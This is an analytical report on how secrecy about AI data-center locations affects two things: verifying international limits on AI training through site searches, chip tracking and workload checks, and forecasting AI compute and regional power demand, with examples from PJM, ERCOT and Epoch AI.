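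Newer counts use different categories. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) counts 1,360 large data centers run by hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The count is based on who operates the site, with no stated cutoff at 10 MW. These data centers have only 48% of the world's capacity. The rest is in colocation centers and other companies' own data centers, some of which must also exceed 10 MW. So the number above 10 MW today is probably higher than the top of the 2023 range, though the two counts aren't directly comparable.

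Hyperscale capacity is still growing quickly. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that it grew 36% in a year and lists 915 future hyperscale sites at various stages.

Visiting them all would be manageable. A team that inspected one site a week could cover about 50 a year, so 30 teams could cover 1,500. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, roughly the size of a 100-chip cluster. Visiting all of those in a year would take 200 to 600 teams, which would still miss any data center that nobody had listed.

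### Following the chips from the factory

Inspectors could also start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend this as the main method between rival countries, and searching for buildings as a supplement. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and very few factories make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced designs.

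An agency could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored site. Any sale would have to go into the registry. The agency could then use the same kind of balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for uranium:

- Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips destroyed

Unlike a satellite search, this calculation works just as well when a building looks ordinary. If 5,000 chips leave the factory and never arrive, inspectors know something is wrong even if they don't know where the chips are. They then need the other methods to find them.

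The weak point in verification is the millions of chips that companies bought before any agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite public data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed under China as a whole and the rest under a mix of smaller and unknown owners. The researchers think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

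That bound is too loose to be reassuring, since a million chips would fill the eight buildings at Abilene about two and a half times. Even a count accurate to within 1% would leave room for a violation, because it could miss 202,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the count would have to be accurate to within roughly 0.25% to rule out a hidden cluster at the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, about 50,500 H100e.

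Governments would therefore have to combine the two approaches at the start of an agreement. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their chips, compare the declarations with several years of sales records, and send inspectors to investigate discrepancies. Sites above 10,000 H100e could stay where they were if their owners installed monitoring equipment, while owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into a limited number of secure facilities. After that, tracking new chips would keep the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing, as long as no country could secretly build an advanced chip factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for the next few years.

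Future chips might report their own locations. A trusted server would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond would prove the chip was less than 150 kilometers from the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure version would take two to four years to develop and deploy, because inspectors would have to be sure the reply came from the registered chip.

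### What would the chips be doing?

Even a perfect list of buildings and chips would not show whether their owners were obeying a limit on training. A declared site with 100,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and be used to answer users' questions for the rest of the year, with no change to its roof or chip count.

To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know how the chips were used over time. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator logs everything the chips run, and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same results. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too little time remains for a forbidden training run. The reruns have to take place on computers that both sides trust not to leak the operator's secrets, and the United States and China have no such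 shared facility.

Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a group that answers questions in text can work with a slow outside connection. Inspectors could install and watch the restricted connections without reading the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, which makes it one of the more practical ideas.

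A complete shutdown would be simpler to verify than a limit on how chips are used. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that the tools for checking chip use aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors could confirm a shutdown from the electricity supply, because a site with no power can't train anything. But a shutdown would also stop the services the treaty was meant to allow, and governments would be much less likely to agree to it.

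### Does commercial secrecy get in the way?

A lawful data center project that hides its owner and tenant can look much like an illegal one, and an analyst looking for an undeclared site would have to examine many such projects. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 future large data centers worldwide, and the Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) found 84 new proposals above 100 MW in six months.

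A hidden owner is useful evidence that a project is illegal only if lawful companies seldom hide their ownership. Suppose one of 1,500 projects is illegal and has no named owner. If half of the lawful projects also hide their owners, a search limited to unnamed projects still has about 750 candidates. If one in twenty does, the search has about 75.

A government that joined an agreement could compel companies to reveal all this. A nondisclosure agreement with a county doesn't excuse a company from a national reporting law, and Scher and colleagues base their plan on compulsory reporting. Officials could also demand sales records and enter buildings. The United States would need new legislation, because its proposed energy survey is confidential and for statistics only. Still, commercial secrecy would not seriously hinder a government investigating its own companies.

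The reply is much weaker when the government is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues distinguish finding chips at home from convincing other countries that nothing is missing. A state that ran a secret project could make every private company report and still leave its own site off the list. Foreign inspectors would need evidence from outside that government's control, such as satellite images, sales records from foreign suppliers and local informants. Land deeds, permits and newspaper reports can also help. Many different people produce them, so it is hard to make them all consistent with a false declaration, though siting secrecy removes some of that evidence.

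The loss would be greatest before an agreement began. Scher and colleagues want countries to start finding out now where chips and nonpublic data centers are, so that they can judge one another's first declarations. If the owners of many lawful sites are still unknown by then, a rival government can't easily tell an omission from an ordinary commercial project. Companies could reduce the problem by naming owners and tenants once construction started, when most commercial reasons for secrecy have expired. Openness in the United States would mainly make US declarations easier for others to believe, since it would not help American inspectors find sites in China.

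Independent trackers would also have difficulty if the official list were confidential, as existing reporting rules suggest it would be. They might find an undeclared data center but could not tell that it was undeclared. Inspectors could check the trackers' findings against the list if they accepted outside evidence. The IAEA already collects and analyzes published scientific literature for its nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could use public maps of data centers in the same way.

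## How does hidden siting affect forecasts of AI compute and power demand?

Siting secrecy does little harm to forecasts of the world's total AI compute, because forecasters can base them on chip sales without knowing where the chips are installed. It does much more harm to forecasts of electricity demand in a particular place. Utilities have to plan power lines and plants years ahead, and they often can't tell whether three requests for power come from three projects or one.

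### Working down from chips or up from sites

A top-down forecast starts with the number of chips manufacturers will sell or the money companies will spend. To forecast compute, an analyst adds expected sales to the chips already in use and multiplies the number of each type by its speed. To forecast power, the analyst instead multiplies by the electricity each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other overhead.

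Outsiders can also estimate power capacity from spending. Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and the rest for the building, land and utility works. At that price, $100 billion buys about 2.6 GW. Spending is a steadier guide to power than to compute because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, while compute also depends on the chip generation.

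Hidden tenants and shell companies don't affect forecasts of compute or power that are based on chip sales, since a chip in an unidentified building still counts as a sale. The large errors come from guesses about growth. In two years, the world's AI compute will be about 11 times as large if it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, but only about six times as large if growth slows to 2.5-fold. Forecasts of power differ even more. In May 2025 Utility Dive compared an upper forecast from the research institute RAND, 347 GW of AI power by 2030, with scenarios from Schneider Electric that ran from 16.5 to 65.3 GW, a disagreement that a complete list of data centers would not have settled.

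Top-down forecasters can also get the timing wrong, because chips can't be used until they have power. NERC, the grid reliability body, has warned that delays in connecting data centers complicate demand forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. If the delays exceed the one-quarter lag Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its use, estimates based on chip sales will overstate the compute in use.

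A bottom-up forecast starts with individual sites:

- Expected demand = the sum, over all sites, of planned power × chance of completion × share of capacity in use

To forecast demand from a list of sites, an analyst needs to know that each site exists, how large it will be and when it will open, all of which secrecy can hide. The analyst also has to allow for sites missing from the list. Epoch AI's tracker, for example, covers only 46% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that percentage from chip sales, so anyone who uses it to scale up the list to a world total is partly making a top-down forecast. But only a list of sites can show where the demand will be.

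Hiding a site's location can hinder a state forecast more than a national one. When Applied Digital announced Delta Forge 1, a forecaster could add the campus to a national total that day, but a planner in Louisiana could not tell from the announcement that it belonged in the state's total.

### Why site-based forecasts end after two or three years

Epoch AI's projections cover only sites where construction has begun, so construction times limit how far ahead they extend. Epoch AI (2025) reported in its November newsletter that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. At that speed, a campus that opens in December 2029 might not break ground until December 2027, and earlier satellite images would show no construction.

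A chart of these projections will therefore tend to flatten after two or three years, even if the industry keeps growing at the same rate. The flattening comes from the rule for which sites to list, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown. Faster construction makes the problem worse, because new sites appear with less warning.

Longer-range forecasts require evidence from before construction, such as land purchases, permit applications and requests for power. Developers most often use code names and subsidiaries at this stage.

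Projects can fall behind schedule after construction starts. Work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site paused in January 2025, so a forecast based on the original schedule would probably have counted that capacity too early. Satellite images can show that work has stopped, but not why or when it will resume. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that, by September 2026, local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening even high-profile projects. Khazna's data center in Ajman was delayed by more than a year.

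Misjudging when sites will open can matter as much as misjudging their size. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a forecaster who expects every site to open six months earlier than it does will overstate the total by about 80%.

### One project, several requests for power

Utilities plan further ahead than trackers do, so they have to consider projects that nobody has started. They use requests for grid connections to fill in their demand projections, according to NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators.

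Developers have good reasons to submit more power requests than they need. Flexential, a data center company, often negotiates with several power providers at once to find out which can deliver first. Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* describes this as close to standard practice. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility regulator, told Utility Dive that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as the chance to use a place is worth more than its price.

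Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center and asks three utilities for power, each time through a different subsidiary and under an NDA. Each utility correctly records a 500 MW request. A regional planner who adds up the requests gets 1,500 MW, and can correct the total only by learning that the three subsidiaries belong to the same developer and are requesting power for the same data center.

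Knowing the company's name would help a utility less with a speculative request, which is for a project the developer may never build anywhere. Even if the utility knew that a request came from Google, it wouldn't know whether Google would build the project. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineer who now runs a grid software company, said that even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need.

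Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many requests are duplicates. Atkinson estimated that there are five to ten times more requests than data centers under construction, but that is one executive's figure, and it combines duplicates with speculative projects. In Minnesota, developers had proposed at least 11 campuses around Minneapolis and St. Paul since 2020, and only Meta's was under construction in early 2025. An official at Great River Energy, a power cooperative there, said some of the requests could be duplicates but there was no good way to tell which.

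A September 2024 survey of 25 large utilities shows that they heavily discount data centers' requests for power. At ten of them, data centers had requested at least half of the utility's current peak demand, but none of the ten expected data centers to reach more than 35% of peak demand within five years.

### How much of the demand is real?

According to ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid for most of Texas, large customers had asked to connect more than 438,000 MW of demand by mid-2026, and nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The grid's record peak demand is 85,508 MW, about a fifth of the total requested.

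ERCOT doesn't count every request in its forecast. The utility Oncor told Texas legislators it was tracking 650 requests totaling 273 GW. ERCOT included 110 GW for Oncor in its preliminary forecast in April 2026, after applying tests such as control of the land, financial commitment and a realistic schedule, according to *Texas AI Buildout* by the newsletter author computeheatrate. These tests remove both duplicate and speculative requests, so the 163 GW difference doesn't measure duplication alone.

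Even after the filtering, ERCOT forecast a peak of 367.79 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW from large projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Current global AI demand gives reason to doubt this forecast. Epoch AI's figures imply that all the world's AI compute now needs about 34 GW of IT power, or less than 50 GW with cooling. The large projects in ERCOT's forecast would add more than five times that amount to one state's grid within six years. That is not impossible, because AI is growing fast and the total includes factories and cryptocurrency mines. But projected demand is far outstripping the supply of chips, according to Utility Dive's editors.

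PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, discounts data centers' power requests in its own forecast. According to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), PJM first separated projects with signed agreements, which it called "firm", from the rest. It generally assumed that a data center would use 70% of the power requested and take at least three years to reach that level. A request for 500 MW would therefore count as 350 MW, phased in over at least three years.

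Next, PJM compared the total with national projections, which supported up to about 30 GW of data center growth in its region between 2025 and 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded what these projections supported. For most utilities with such requests, PJM counted none of the requests before 2030 and half after that, and it often reduced the remainder further to fit the national total.

PJM's next forecast for summer 2027 was 4,400 MW lower than the previous year's. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* attributes the drop to the test for financial commitment. Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) also reports that PJM screened out "ghost projects", its term for requests that developers send to several utilities while shopping for a site. But PJM changed its economic and electric vehicle forecasts at the same time, so the 4,400 MW drop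 does not measure ghost projects alone.

These corrections affect household bills. Before the forecast came out, Maryland's utility consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, argued in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that the additions utilities had proposed would raise prices in PJM's next capacity auction, where PJM buys future power supply, and would require more transmission lines. If the data centers never opened, existing customers could have to pay for the equipment.

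### Asking developers about their other requests

Planners can reduce double counting without making any project public. Under PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), utilities must ask customers without firm agreements whether they have made duplicate requests, inside or outside the PJM region. A utility that learns of duplicates must report the number of sites and megawatts, and PJM then discounts the requests in proportion. If a customer makes three requests for one 500 MW project, each would normally count as about 167 MW. PJM can give one site more weight if the project there has passed an important milestone.

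PJM also asks for each project's owner, location, land status and permits, and it requires NDAs or equivalent agreements that let utilities share this information. If a utility leaves out customer details, PJM may reduce or reject its figures. PJM keeps data on individual sites confidential, so residents may still learn nothing. The main weakness is that planners depend on customers to answer honestly, and a subsidiary that hides its parent company from the utility may also hide its other power requests.

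Texas is taking a similar approach. A 2025 law requires the state's utility commission to write rules by December 2026 that make large customers disclose similar requests elsewhere, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The proposed rules, described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, would require disclosure if the other request could lead the customer to withdraw its Texas project, change it substantially or delay it by a year or more.

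To account for speculative projects, forecasters need a record of how often earlier requests became data centers. Howland reported that the US Energy Department supported continuous tracking of projects in its October 2026 filing on PJM, and this tracking would produce such a record. The department was concerned with who pays for new power plants, but forecasters could use the record to replace a rule such as "count half" with the share of similar projects that developers had completed.

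PJM's board also told its staff to tackle duplicate requests, and PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to review utilities' figures and produce an independent forecast (Bobbio, 2026, *Third Party Review of Large Load Adjustment Forecast*). The consultants are forecasting data center demand from 2027 to 2047. They build one forecast from individual projects and another from the wider market, then reconcile the two (Stover and Patria, 2026, *Charles River Associates Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology*).

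### When errors cancel out

A forecaster who adds up many sites may know the total better than any single site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Suppose an analyst estimates 20 sites at 100 MW each, with errors of that size. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sites:

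- Error factor for the total ≈ 1.4^(1/√20) ≈ 1.08

The analyst can then be 80% confident that the true total is within about 8% of 2,000 MW, or between roughly 1,850 and 2,150 MW.

But the errors may share a cause, such as a wrong figure for Amazon's standard building. If all 20 estimates are wrong by the same factor, the total could be from about 1,430 to 2,800 MW, and adding more sites would not reduce the percentage error. A mixture of shared and independent errors is more likely. If shared errors account for half of the variance, the error factor for the total is about 1.28 with 20 sites and still 1.27 with 1,000.

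Real sites also differ in size, so their errors cancel less. Colossus 2 alone has 8% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. This arithmetic excludes sites missing from the list, which add far more uncertainty to the world total than 8%.

PJM has published a small real-world test. The table compares its 2025 forecast of demand from large customers, mostly data centers, with the peak that July, using figures from PJM (2026).

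| Utility zone | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 5,563 MW | 4,970 MW | 12% too high |
| American Electric Power | 1,726 MW | 1,761 MW | 2% too low |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago area) | 623 MW | 546 MW | 14% too high |
| All zones combined | 8,167 MW | 7,735 MW | 6% too high |

The combined error is smaller than the errors for Dominion and Commonwealth Edison, partly because PJM had left some small loads elsewhere out of its forecast. The forecast was for the same year, when most of the customers were probably already connected, so its error is weak evidence of how accurate the figures for 2032 will be. Outsiders can't check every zone this way, because many have no historical data. For Baltimore, PJM withheld the monthly figures because they would reveal a single customer's demand.

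### Studies built on incomplete lists

Researchers who use a tracker's data inherit its gaps. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes a model of how AI contributes to national power, which it measures partly by the total speed of a country's AI computing. For the data center figures in their supplement, Clancy and Naugle started with 19 projects from Epoch AI's data and removed those with no value for compute, power or cost. That left 11 projects, ten in the United States and one in China.

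Anyone who treated these 11 sites as a census would credit China with about 6% of their combined compute, all from one Alibaba campus, and would miss Huawei's Horinger campus. The entries with missing values were probably not a random sample either, since values are most likely to be missing for projects that haven't opened or that outsiders know little about.

The supplement also shows how errors can enter when researchers reuse estimates. Clancy and Naugle count each H100 as 4 quadrillion operations a second, about twice the figure Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent, so their computing totals are about twice what Epoch AI's method would give. They list Abilene at 295 MW, almost exactly Epoch AI's facility power for two buildings, and then multiply by 1.14 to allow for cooling and other overheads. That appears to count the overheads twice. The published model is qualitative, so its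 conclusions don't depend on these numbers, but the mistakes would matter more in the numerical simulation the researchers plan.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a different source of bias. It takes existing sites from S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, rather than from Epoch AI's list of data centers. It covers only Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple, so it leaves out SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites.

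To predict where these companies would build next, the researchers had a language model read company reports, government documents and news. The model gave a region a higher probability if the documents about it were relevant and positive in tone. The prediction would be misleading if a company publicly praised one state while buying land in another through a shell company. For older sites, the researchers divided each company's electricity use among regions by the number of sites, so a small campus counted as much as a large one. The Pew and Manhattan Institute charts showed how much it can matter to count sites without regard to size.

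Chen and colleagues project that the six companies' data centers will use 239 to 295 terawatt-hours in 2030. To check this, they took the International Energy Agency's projection of 945 terawatt-hours for all data centers, assumed that hyperscale sites would use 70% of that and the six companies 40% of the hyperscale share, and got 265. This supports their total if those shares are right, but it doesn't test their regional results, such as the estimate that data center demand in Ireland will approach half of local power generation.

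### Which forecasts still work

The table ranks common forecasts by how much siting secrecy interferes with them. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Forecast | Main evidence | Harm from siting secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute over the next two years | Chip sales and spending | Very little |
| Capacity of large sites already under construction, over the next two years | Satellite images, permits, company schedules | Little |
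| Power demand across a large region in two years | Signed agreements with utilities | Some |
| Power demand across a large region in six years | Requests for power | Considerable |
| New demand in a particular county | Land deals, permits, one utility's requests | Severe |
| One AI developer's share of compute | Leases, cloud contracts, company statements | Severe |

Demand is hard to forecast for a single county partly because the county may have too few proposed projects for the outcomes to average out. Suppose 15% of requests lead to a data center, in line with Atkinson's estimate. A regional planner with 100 unrelated requests for 200 MW each can expect about 15 data centers, or 3,000 MW. A county with one such request has an expected demand of 30 MW, but it will get either 200 MW or nothing. Officials there need to know who the developer is, whether it has signed a power contract and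 whether it is negotiating elsewhere.

Forecasting one AI developer's share of compute is hard even when the data centers are well known. If Delta Forge 1 opens on schedule with 300 MW of recent Nvidia chips, it will add roughly 350,000 to 740,000 H100e in 2027, depending on the chip generation, but nobody outside the deal can say which AI developer will use it. Companies' announcements are a better guide to their totals than any map of their sites, since researchers could link at most 64% of Anthropic's contracted capacity to particular sites. New contracts can also change the shares faster than companies can build data centers. Before Anthropic's deal for the first Colossus site, forecasters would have counted that site's capacity as xAI's.
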